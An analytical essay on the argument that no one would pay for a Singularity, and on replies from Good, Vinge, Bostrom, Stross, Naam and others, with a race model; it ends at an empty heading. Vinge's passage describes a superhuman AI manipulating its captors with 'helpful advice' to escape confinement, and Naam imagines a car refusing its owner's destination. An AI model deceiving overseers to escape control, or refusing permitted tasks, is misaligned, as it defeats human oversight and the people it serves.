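# Does basic economics rule out the Singularity? The argument and the replies to it

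## What the argument says and what it assumes

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer follow or direct it. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about progress so rapid that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue" past a certain point. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines that design better machines might bring that about. Most of the debate since then has been about whether such machines can exist, and when. In a smaller dispute about economics, some writers argue that a Singularity won't happen even if engineers could produce one, because nobody with money or power has a reason to pay for machines that improve themselves and end up serving people worse than ordinary software. Others answer that competition between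 companies, damage to bystanders and mistakes could bring such machines about anyway.

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in circulation. They range from accelerating technology to literally infinite progress in a finite time, a version that he thought few people, if any, found plausible. People still use the word loosely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and he meant a stretch of one continuous exponential curve with no single tipping point. Plenty of people would happily choose rapid progress that they could still direct, so an argument that nobody would want a Singularity has to use the stricter sense, in which people lose the ability to follow or direct what happens.

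### The argument in steps

A tool is software that answers or computes on request and leaves every decision to act to a person. A route planner, for example, shows three ways to the airport, and the driver picks one. An agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It would book the taxi, move the flight if traffic got bad, and pay for both. A self-improving system is an AI system that does a substantial part of the work of making itself or its successor more capable. Such a system needn't be an agent, though people usually imagine it as one. A tool that engineers consult all day while they write its replacement may also do a substantial part of the work.

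With those terms, the no-demand argument runs as follows.

1. People build a system, or come to rely on it, only if they expect more from it than from the alternatives.
2. A self-improving system with ends other than its users' gives those users less than a simpler tool.
3. So nobody with the resources to build or run such a system will choose it.
4. A Singularity needs somebody to choose such a system.
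5. So no Singularity will occur.

Step 1 is close to a definition of demand, and few people on either side dispute it. The argument depends mostly on step 2, and especially on its qualification ("with ends other than its users'"). If a self-improving system did exactly what its users wanted, people would eagerly choose it over the simpler tool. To rule out a Singularity of that kind, a defender of the argument has to add that buyers care enough about being able to follow what the machine does to give up its benefits. Some would, but a patient whom the machine had cured of cancer might not care at all.

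Step 1 is about people, but most buyers of expensive software are companies. Their demand is derived demand, which means they want a good only because it helps make something else that people want. A bakery buys flour because its customers want bread. If they stopped buying bread, the bakery would stop ordering flour from the mill, and the mill would stop ordering grain from the farm. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended this to a whole economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). The first companies had to sell to humans, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. Every company therefore exists to satisfy human demand, directly or indirectly. Nobody wants a closed loop of machines trading with machines, so no company would finance one "except by accident", an exception that step 3 does not include.

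### Three different outcomes

An intelligence explosion is the version of the Singularity in which machines design better machines, with each generation arriving more quickly than the last. Steps 1 to 3 apply most strongly at the start, when people must still pay for the chips, electricity and engineers. They apply less with each later generation, because people's preference for simpler tools only matters while people can still act on it. The argument therefore has to show that the process would stop early, which is difficult because the early generations are the most likely to be obedient and useful. A company that buys the fifth generation because it is a good product may also be helping to fund the fiftieth, which it never chose.

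Explosive growth is economic growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grows by a steady 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years, whereas under explosive growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Step 2 hardly applies to this outcome, because cheap, obedient tools could in principle produce it even if no machine had strange purposes. Step 4 is false of it, so anyone who wants to deny explosive growth needs a different argument.

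Humans could gradually lose direction of the economy without any dramatic machine. Firms, banks and government offices would hand over one decision after another, each time because software does that job better or more cheaply. Step 1 holds at every handover and even drives the process. Step 4 is the problem, because nobody ever faces a choice between an economy that humans direct and one that they don't.

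### Two other economic objections

People often conflate the no-demand argument with two others from economics. The more familiar one is that improvement gets harder as it proceeds. The *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* uses computer chips as an example: the price of a semiconductor plant has soared, and the best transistors are about ten atoms across, which leaves little room to shrink them. Thorstad also doubts that intelligence will rise in proportion to the underlying technology, even if that technology improves exponentially.

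The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* reaches the same objection by considering the machine's budget. An AI can't spend the same resources on both improving itself and something else, and the essay assumes that it reinvests a tenth. A machine that excels at hardware design would do best to sell hardware designs and buy its software improvements from others, as a human specialist would. It would also have no obvious private advantage in programming, because advances in programming technique soon reach human programmers as better tools.

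The remaining objection is that the rest of the economy would hold growth back. A bottleneck is an input that is hard to replace and therefore limits the whole process, however cheap the other inputs become. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, pointed out that a tractor can have thousands of parts, and that even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the tractor only a little. By the same reasoning, brilliant software in an economy that still needs ports, permits and surgeons would improve the whole by less than its brilliance suggests. (Hanson didn't conclude that a Singularity was impossible. In the same essay he read history as a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate and thought another might be close.)

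Both objections concern how far and how fast the process would go if people wanted it. The no-demand argument is that they won't want it, and different evidence bears on that. Heavy spending by companies on AI that improves AI would count against the no-demand argument but would not affect the two objections. If that spending produced smaller improvements each year, this would do little to support the no-demand argument. The arguments are connected in one way, because a buyer who expects poor returns from self-improvement will pay less for it. But that buyer is turning down a product for performing poorly, while buyers in the no-demand argument turn it down because it pursues its own ends.

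### Where it could fail

The argument can fail at four points, even if each step looks reasonable at first. A choice may be good for the chooser but bad for society as a whole. Buyers may be wrong about what they bought. Many small choices may add up to an outcome nobody chose, and the buyers may no longer be people.

Step 1 counts only what the chooser expects to gain, so it leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. A driver who joins the motorway at rush hour, for example, thinks about her own delay and ignores the seconds she adds for everyone behind her. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a self-improving system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of accidental damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the world can expect to lose on balance. But if the company would bear only a hundredth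 of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it can expect to come out $900 million ahead. It therefore builds the system, which is consistent with step 1.

Rivals make this worse. In a race, each developer gains by moving faster or taking more risk than its rivals, though all might prefer that none did. Suppose two village shops would both like Sundays off. If one opens, it takes the other's customers, so the other opens too, and they end up sharing the same trade over seven days instead of six. A race changes the alternatives in step 1, because a developer must now choose between the risky system and a simpler tool in a market where a competitor already has the risky system. The simpler tool can then be the worse choice, even if everybody would have been happier had nobody started the race.

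Step 1 concerns what people expect, and step 2 concerns what they get, so step 3 follows only if buyers can tell in advance which systems have ends other than theirs. People often buy bad used cars, even though a car stays the same after the sale. A self-improving system changes, so a buyer who tested the January version may by June rely on one that nobody has tested. Markets do seem to correct such mistakes for most software, because disappointed customers leave, sellers lose their reputations, and the next buyer knows better. But this works only when the mistakes are visible and the customer survives them, and the people who worry about a Singularity are worried about a mistake that is hidden or that the customer doesn't survive.

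Small choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose, as when people shop online and the shops in their town close. *Ascended Economy?* describes a similar problem in chains of companies. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the final customer, and each layer serves the one below it slightly wrongly, the hundredth may be doing something that no customer would recognise as a service. Alexander's example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit signal delays between the two markets. He couldn't say which human need the platforms would meet, and he admitted that he didn't know whether anything limits how much of an economy can look like that. A defender of the no-demand argument can answer that people still hold the money at the end of the chain and can stop paying, but that only helps if they notice the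 fault and can trace it through the other layers.

The last weak point is the word "people" in step 1. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, one commenter defined final consumption as spending that isn't meant to make more money later, and asked how an AI could do it. If it can't, all machine demand derives from human demand and the argument holds. One reply pointed to Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets because he has wanted to since childhood. An AI that pursued a large project for its own sake, whether a cure for cancer or a paperclip factory, would spend in much the same way. The response was that an AI's spending is its owners' spending unless someone can show that its choices are independent of theirs, and this seems to be the crux. Alexander argued that the danger is limited because a non-human buyer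 has only as much influence as its share of the money. A software-run charity with a tenth of a percent of the world's wealth, for example, would shift the economy by about that much. The no-demand argument doesn't limit how large that share could grow.

### Precluded or merely unlikely

The claim that economics rules out the Singularity requires the argument's steps to hold without exception, for every company, government and rich eccentric with the means, for as long as the means exist. The weaker claim that economics makes it unlikely requires only that incentives mostly discourage it. No author seems to have made the stronger claim explicitly, so that version of the argument is a reconstruction. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling came closest when he wrote on the website Edge in 2013 that "a Singularity has no business model" and that it was "just not happening". But he also relied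 on engineering, since he thought computer hardware was not racing out of control, and his economic remark described who was interested in 2013. Alexander made neither claim. His phrase "except by accident" referred to companies financing closed loops, and in the same essay he guessed that superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" and bring on some kind of singularity before people had time to build an economy around it.

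The difference matters because the word in step 3 is "nobody", so a single exception makes it false. Suppose that fifty organisations could afford to build such a system, and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of choosing to over some period. Each one will almost certainly decline, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 percent. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because real organisations copy one another. Still, an argument can be right about nearly every buyer and wrong about the outcome. It is stronger when the system costs so much that there are only two or three potential buyers.

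Sandberg observed that published growth models usually avoid explosive growth because economists choose equations that rule it out. In one paper he quoted, a description of how knowledge grows counted as "plausible" only if knowledge never became infinite in finite time. This is a condition on the model and doesn't involve buyers. Sandberg thought it unwarranted, because a model can describe the approach to a sharp change quite well even if it stops applying before anything becomes infinite.

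## 1965 to 1998: competition as the reason the Singularity would come

The main reply to the no-demand argument predates it. Bruce Sterling said in 2013 that a Singularity had no business model. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already written that competition would lead somebody to build superhuman machines even if every government was terrified of them. He was explaining why he thought nobody would be able to stop, not answering an objection from economics.

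### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) on talks he had given, including one in Los Angeles in October 1962. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would start what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since other machines would design them.

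Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also replied to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would waste money, but he guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the price. He put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he wasn't sure whether the value would be positive or negative.

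He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Step 2 of the no-demand argument applies only if the machine isn't docile, and in that case somebody has to explain why anyone would build it.

In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quoted in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Although he had at first thought people ought to want the machine, he now expected them to build it whether or not they should.

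### Vinge on bans and safety rules

Vinge (1993) made the argument from competition at much greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He presented the essay that March at a symposium in Ohio, and NASA published the proceedings as *Vision-21* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

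Vinge argued that if a Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and feared it, work would continue, because every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law or custom against these advances, like the one against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". For example, a film studio that gave up computer effects would lose its audience to a studio that still used them, and an air force that gave up computer guidance might lose a war.

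Vinge inferred from the size of the advantage that any law against building the machine would fail, but he didn't consider how hard the machine would be to hide. His argument works only if someone can evade the ban. If a dozen countries can each build the machine in a basement, somebody probably will. If two countries control all the factories that can make the necessary chips, and each can inspect the other's, there may be nobody who can build it in secret.

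Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought physical confinement was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape.

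The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

This is nearly the reverse of the no-demand argument. According to step 2, a system with ends of its own serves its users worse than a simpler tool does, whereas Vinge thought the safe version would serve them worse. Both can be true, for different buyers. Drivers accept the added weight of brakes because they are in the car when it crashes. A hospital would probably accept a slower diagnostic system that followed strict rules, since the hospital pays when a patient dies. A trading firm that keeps its profits in good years and leaves others with the losses from a crash might well choose the system without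 rules. So Vinge's claim is plausible where buyers would lose more from a rule than from the harm it prevents, but he gave no reason to think this is always so.

The essay's appeal to competition is also in tension with another of its claims. Vinge criticised Good for not pursuing the disturbing consequences of his own idea, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". If so, it is hard to see what advantage its owner would get. Competition explains why people would keep building more capable machines as long as the machines obey, but building one that doesn't obey needs some other explanation.

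The best explanation for why developers would build a machine that doesn't obey them is ignorance, and Vinge more or less supplied it. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and they were only "tweaking some parameters". If developers can't tell which machine will be the last obedient one, each of them has a reason to build the next. The reply therefore combines rivalry with error, and it is weaker with only one of them, because a developer without rivals could stop early to be safe, and a developer who knew exactly where obedience ended could race to that point and stop.

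Vinge also described a route to superhuman intelligence in which nobody builds a separate machine. He called it intelligence amplification, meaning better networks, better interfaces and closer teamwork between people and computers. He thought it was probably an easier route than AI, and that most of the people working on it didn't recognise it as one. One of his examples was equipment that would let people use a computer network without sitting at a desk, which he said fitted known economic advantages so well that companies were already putting a lot of effort into it. The no-demand argument has little force here, since every purchase on this route is of a tool. Vinge had hoped that the route would also be clearly safer, but he admitted that it wasn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a "rather sinister elite".

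The symposium ended with a panel discussion, and NASA printed the transcript. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that companies would automate themselves completely, from the president to the sales force, and go on competing. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked why they would have to compete. He said real corporations were already so interlocked that he couldn't think of two whose relationship was purely adversarial. He suspected that computers would cooperate unless somebody programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably come from people with a motive for making them competitive. Moravec thought restraint might suit everyone in a closed market but would end once a frontier such as outer space opened, because whichever company spread fastest would come to dominate.

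Near the end, Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA, asked whether people wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years. Krueger replied that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". He began to say what would happen to anyone who didn't get there first, but Stoker spoke again before he finished. He then said that people had conceded plenty to machines before without being hurt much, so he didn't expect them to be very upset.

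### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson thought people talked about the Singularity too loosely, so he invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's version of it. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Then, for two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

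Nick Bostrom, a philosopher later known for his work on the risks of AI, came closest to the no-demand argument. He argued that people might be able to predict quite a lot about the world after a Singularity, because a superintelligence would keep whatever values its makers gave it. In principle, those values could be anything. Its sole purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and the only implausible part, he thought, was that it was "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" such a superintelligence.

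This remark, which Bostrom put in parentheses, is almost exactly step 3. He wrote that a superintelligence might still get unintended values by accident, though only if somebody made a serious mistake. His remark therefore covers a machine that somebody orders for the sake of the benches, but not one that somebody orders for another reason and specifies badly. For example, a city council that wanted more seating in its parks might phrase the request carelessly and get the same result. The remark is less reassuring if serious mistakes are likely, and a developer in a hurry presumably makes more of them.

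Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, doubted that the change would be abrupt and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He was confident that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but he didn't see why they would then leap beyond it, since human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make themselves much smarter. Even if the leap came, he expected the effects to be gradual, because a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much gain in productivity, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them.

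More's point about money gives some help to the no-demand argument. If a superintelligence has to keep buying things and persuading partners, people get more chances to refuse. But More expected firms to absorb these systems because they were useful, and a system that depends on customers has every reason to please them. His doubts would make the process slower without removing the buyers. His evidence also comes from companies that had to change old habits, and a company founded around the new machines would have no old habits to change. (Hanson had doubts of his own about speed, but they were about growth rates and not about who would pay.)

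Anders Sandberg's comment bears more directly on competition. Vinge had assumed that whoever gets a technology first gains a decisive advantage, but Sandberg pointed out that this depends on how quickly the technology spreads. If having one useful invention helps a group get the next one sooner, and inventions arrive faster than others can copy them, the gap keeps widening and a small group might end up dominant. If copying is fast, the gap closes. Sandberg gave the example of mobile phones in Sweden. In the 1980s hardly anyone but the rich had one, and people nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one, and it was no longer a status symbol. A developer who expects rivals to copy everything within six months has less reason to race to be first.

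The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether very intelligent machines would compete with people. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that a superintelligence might prefer a niche humans don't occupy. This is a reason to worry less about what the machines do once they exist, but it doesn't affect the rivalry between the people building them.

In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. He ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very abrupt change through many small machines spread across a network, and the second most likely was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage the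 complexity of their software. In 1993 he had given similar reasons why the Singularity might not happen, citing limits on hardware and design but not a shortage of willing buyers.

Hanson was disappointed. He had complained during the debate that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress. After Vinge's restatement he gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come along with superhumans.

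### A game with two developers

A small game can make Vinge's claim about competition more precise. Two developers each decide whether to build a self-improving system or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets a score, invented for this example, for how well it does overall. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2.

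| One developer's choice | Its result if the rival holds back | Its result if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |
| Build, with an expected loss of 2 from its own system | 2 | 0 |

The top two rows show that if the rival holds back, building gives 4 instead of 3. If the rival builds, building gives 2 instead of 1. Building is the better choice either way, so both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two village shops that both open on Sundays are in one, and Vinge's argument requires the competitors to be in one too.

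Now suppose each developer expects to lose 2 from its own system, perhaps because the system may wreck the company or kill its staff. The bottom row replaces the middle one. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 3 by holding back and 2 by building. If the rival builds, the developer gets 1 by holding back and 0 by building. Holding back is better either way, so the race doesn't start.

In this game, building is worth exactly 1 more than holding back, whatever the rival does, so any expected loss above 1 from building reverses the choice. As with any externality, only the builder's own share of the harm counts in the decision. If the expected harm to the whole world is 20, a developer who bears 2 percent of it loses 0.4 and builds, while one who bears 10 percent loses 2 and holds back. The reply from competition therefore works only when the private gain from building exceeds the builder's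 own share of the harm. Laws that make companies pay for damage raise that share, although a company can't pay more than its assets are worth. If the harm is that everybody dies, the builder's share is as large as it could be, but it affects the decision only if the builder believes the risk is real.

So far, a developer's loss has depended on whether it builds a system of its own. The result changes if the loss comes from one shared disaster that is just as likely with one system in the world as with two. If the rival builds, the developer now bears the loss of 2 whether or not it builds, so building leaves it with 0 and holding back leaves it with minus 1. If the rival holds back, the developer can avoid the disaster by holding back too, which gives it 3 rather than the 2 it would get by building. Its best choice is then to do whatever the rival does. If both hold back or both build, neither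 will regret its choice, given what the other did.

In this version, the belief that someone else will get there first can be self-fulfilling, because a developer who acts on it by building gives its rival a good reason to build as well. Vinge treated the belief as a fact about human competitiveness, but here it is a guess about one particular rival, so a developer with good evidence that the rival had stopped would have a reason to stop too.

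### Racing to the Precipice

The game offers a yes or no choice, but most developers decide how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that decision in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

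A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, the outcome is worth 1 minus a quantity called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.7, everybody knows this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The runner-up can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth half), so the runner-up cuts its precautions and wins. The runner-up stops gaining from this only when the leader lowers its own safety level to 0.4. In general, the leader's safety level settles at its capability lead divided by the enmity,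 up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, total enmity lowers the safety level to 0.2, while an enmity of 0.2 or less allows full precautions.

More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, because the gap between the two most capable teams tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is total, and each team knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster is about 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

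There are exceptions when enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.1, adding a third team lowers the risk from about 39 to 38 percent. An extra team makes it more likely that the winner is very capable, and a very capable team can take more precautions and still win.

Unexpectedly, the figures for total enmity fall to 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five if no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Without that knowledge, it has to allow for the possibility that it is far ahead or far behind, and in either case cutting precautions would gain it nothing. This doesn't show that developers should keep secrets, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. Real developers who wanted to agree on precautions would need to check on each other, which would probably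 reveal their capabilities.

The lesson of this model also differs from that of the two-developer game. In a disaster every team loses everything, including the team that caused it, so no builder can leave the others to bear the loss alone. The teams still take large risks, partly because they can't hold back as the developers in the earlier game could. Somebody always builds the AI, and a team that takes full precautions may only let a more careless one win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the race had already begun, whereas the no-demand argument is about whether it would start.

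Other assumptions in the model raise the risk. Only the winner gets a prize, and the teams choose only once, so nobody can reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. Safety only slows a team down, since the model leaves out the customers that a reputation for safety might attract in a market.

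## 2004 to 2014: the argument that nobody would want one

Apart from Nick Bostrom's aside about park benches, the critics of 1998 said little about demand. Between 2004 and 2014, three science-fiction writers took up the argument that there would be none. Bruce Sterling raised it as a joke in a talk and asserted it plainly nine years later. Charles Stross gave reasons for it, and Ramez Naam turned it into a claim about incentives. All three addressed general audiences and mixed the argument with other objections to the Singularity.

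### No business model and no sponsor

Sterling (2004) said in *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, that the Singularity now felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble because it had no business model. During the bubble, investors had bought shares in websites with no plan for charging anyone, so he was mocking a fashion at least as much as making a claim about demand. His more serious complaint was that enthusiasts never defined "intelligence". Without a definition, he said, it is easy to "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed".

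Sterling didn't call the Singularity impossible, and he spent part of the talk on how people might slow it down. One of his ideas was to commercialise the science, so that researchers would lose their prestige and become mercenaries, though he thought the result would still be dangerous. Vinge, by contrast, had expected commerce to speed up the machines' development. Sterling also said he did worry about human thinking becoming an industrial product, which companies might well pay for.

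One of his examples of a past event that resembled a Singularity was the atomic bomb, which also had no business model. The American government paid for it during a war, partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. A technology can therefore be funded even if it has no customers.

By 2013 Sterling had extended his claim to sponsors. On Edge he wrote that no "major power group" was interested in provoking a Singularity and that "nobody who matters" saw a reason to create one. His example was Google, which had just hired Ray Kurzweil, the best-known promoter of the idea. Sterling thought Google was too firmly commercial to ever finance a cataclysm that ended the human era. He was surely right that no board would approve a project described that way. But his argument addressed people who set out to provoke a Singularity, not a company that pays for a long series of better products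 only to sell them.

Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, made roughly this reply. He thought Sterling was wrong to imagine the Singularity as the outcome of a project to build self-aware machines. He expected it to come from specialised systems that companies and armies already wanted, such as question-answering software, trading programs and weapons. He thought these systems would eventually operate beyond human understanding and control. He mentioned one AI researcher's estimate that the move from keyword search to real question-answering was worth about a trillion dollars. He also counted Kurzweil's job at Google as evidence, since the company had hired him to help it compete with Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

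Sterling and Dvorsky agreed that Google was paying for ordinary products but disagreed about where those products would lead. A trillion-dollar market for answers would explain why companies pay for the early steps, but it doesn't show that the later ones would escape anyone's control.

Dvorsky also quoted Kevin Drum, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, who was astonished by Sterling's article. Drum wrote that if people never achieved true AI, the obstacle would be technical, because there was plenty of interest and plenty of money to be made. He didn't know whether a Singularity would follow. If it did, he thought it would be "a natural evolution of AI" and wouldn't need a business model of its own. This directly contradicts step 4 of the no-demand argument, that a Singularity needs somebody to choose it.

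### Stross on machines that serve

Many readers of *Accelerando*, a book by the British novelist Charles Stross, assumed from it that he believed in the Singularity. He corrected them in June 2011 with a blog essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*. The essay covers superintelligent AI, copying human minds into computers, and the idea that we already live in a simulation. The part about AI comes closest to stating the no-demand argument in full.

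Stross thought human-equivalent AI was unlikely, and he assumed that superhuman AI would have to come through it. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies and survived because it helped primates survive. Much of what helped primates is useless to people who have spent years developing a machine to do work for them. They will want it to recognise what they need and to take hints, but they will probably leave out what Stross called the annoying bits, such as sleeping for a third of the day, laziness, emotional instability and "having motivations of its own".

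He said he wouldn't want machines such as a self-driving car that argued about the destination, a robot housekeeper that spent its time watching sport on television, or an abandoned software project that sued him for maintenance. He expected future machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

Leaving out most of the traits on Stross's list would make a machine more useful. An AI that never slept, sulked or slacked off would be worth more to a research laboratory than a human of equal skill. Only the lack of the last trait, motivations of its own, counts against a Singularity, and only if a machine without them couldn't help to build a better one.

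Stross also described a design he credited to another novelist, Karl Schroeder. Some people with brain damage locate their sense of self in an external object. An engineer might build a similar trait into an AI on purpose, so that it experiences its owner's needs as its own. Stross thought such a machine could still harm its owner by accident, but would be no more likely to turn on him deliberately than a person is to shoot himself in the head. He thought it equally unlikely to make itself into a higher intelligence with different motivations.

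He was less certain than the title of the essay suggests. He began by saying that he couldn't prove there would be no sudden take-off and could only guess at the odds. His summary rejected a fast take-off, a slow one and anything else of the kind, but he then concluded that he wasn't ruling these things out and merely thought it unwise to live as if they would arrive in his lifetime. A reader of Robin Hanson's blog quoted him as saying, in the discussion of the essay, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." He explained that he was deathly tired of fans who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

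Another difficulty is that Stross's forecast assumes people won't build a machine that doesn't benefit them. That is close to the view of people as rational economic actors, which he called "a drastic over-simplification of human behaviour" in an aside about libertarianism. He partly admitted that he was making this assumption when he wrote that people were at risk of disaster only if they harboured self-destructive impulses.

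One of his readers, who signed as Simon, said he wouldn't rely on any argument of the form "nobody will want to build an X". He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one tomorrow if they could, whatever the consequences.

Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the same point more forcefully. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quoted his answer to Stross: "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." He wanted AIs that would try to raise themselves to a higher level, and he said that if one country shut his group down, the group would move to another. The journal's writer found this alarming and compared it to the logic of Marxist revolution.

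Anissimov's answer refutes the claim that nobody wants a Singularity. It has less force against Sterling's "nobody who matters", because the Singularity Institute was a small charity and could want a machine without being able to pay for it. But people with more money might have come to share its view. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked at the institute, wrote that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. A donor or government that believed both claims would have a strong motive to be first and to proceed carefully.

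### Naam and the car with opinions

Ramez Naam wrote novels about brain implants and taught at Singularity University, so people assumed that he expected a Singularity soon. In February 2014 he explained in a guest post on Stross's blog why he didn't. An updated version on his own site, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, separates two ideas that share the name. One is Vinge's intelligence explosion, which Naam rejected mainly because he expected diminishing returns. The other, which he associated with Kurzweil, is the arrival of digital minds that are sentient (able to feel and have experiences) and set their own goals.

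He wrote that there was "a huge lack of incentive" to build these digital minds. He asked readers whether they would like a self-driving car with opinions of its own, which might one day ask for a raise, refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, or not feel like driving them where they wanted to go. The alternative was a car with no sentience that drove extremely well and did as it was told. He then asked the same question about their search engine and their toaster.

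Naam also argued that companies had little reason to build a sentient AI. He thought Google's search engine was almost certainly the most profitable AI in the world, yet it wasn't sentient, and making it sentient would bring Google no advantage. The research could take decades, nobody could cap the cost, and there was no obvious product at the end. These are good reasons for an ordinary company to stay away, but they would be equally good reasons to avoid nuclear fusion research, which governments have funded since the 1950s.

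Naam also expected ethical questions to slow research tremendously. Switching off a sentient machine might be murder, and the machine might ask for privacy, freedom or the vote. He doubted that any investor or university would want to deal with such questions. Stross had called similar questions "huge show-stoppers" and suggested that society might restrict experiments on borderline minds, as it restricts experiments on human embryos.

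Both writers assumed that the developer would bear the ethical burden, but without a law most of the harm would fall on the machine. That harm would be an externality, like the suffering of factory-farmed pigs. Almost everybody agrees that pigs can feel pain, yet farmers raise hundreds of millions of them. A law that gave machines rights would change developers' incentives, but they might respond by making equally clever machines that don't feel anything, if they knew how.

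Naam fully believed that people could build digital minds, but he ended his post by saying he didn't see a Singularity coming "for quite a long time". Stross was similarly cautious once he had finished his summary. Only Sterling wrote as though the matter were closed.

The caution was sensible. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (January 2011), Nielsen wrote that a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. He would have found it hard to take an estimate of 1 percent seriously, because it would require a deep understanding of human thought that he believed nobody had. He was writing about whether people could build the machine, but equal confidence that they would never choose to build it would require a deep understanding of what every future government, company and billionaire will want.

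### Hertling's answer to Naam

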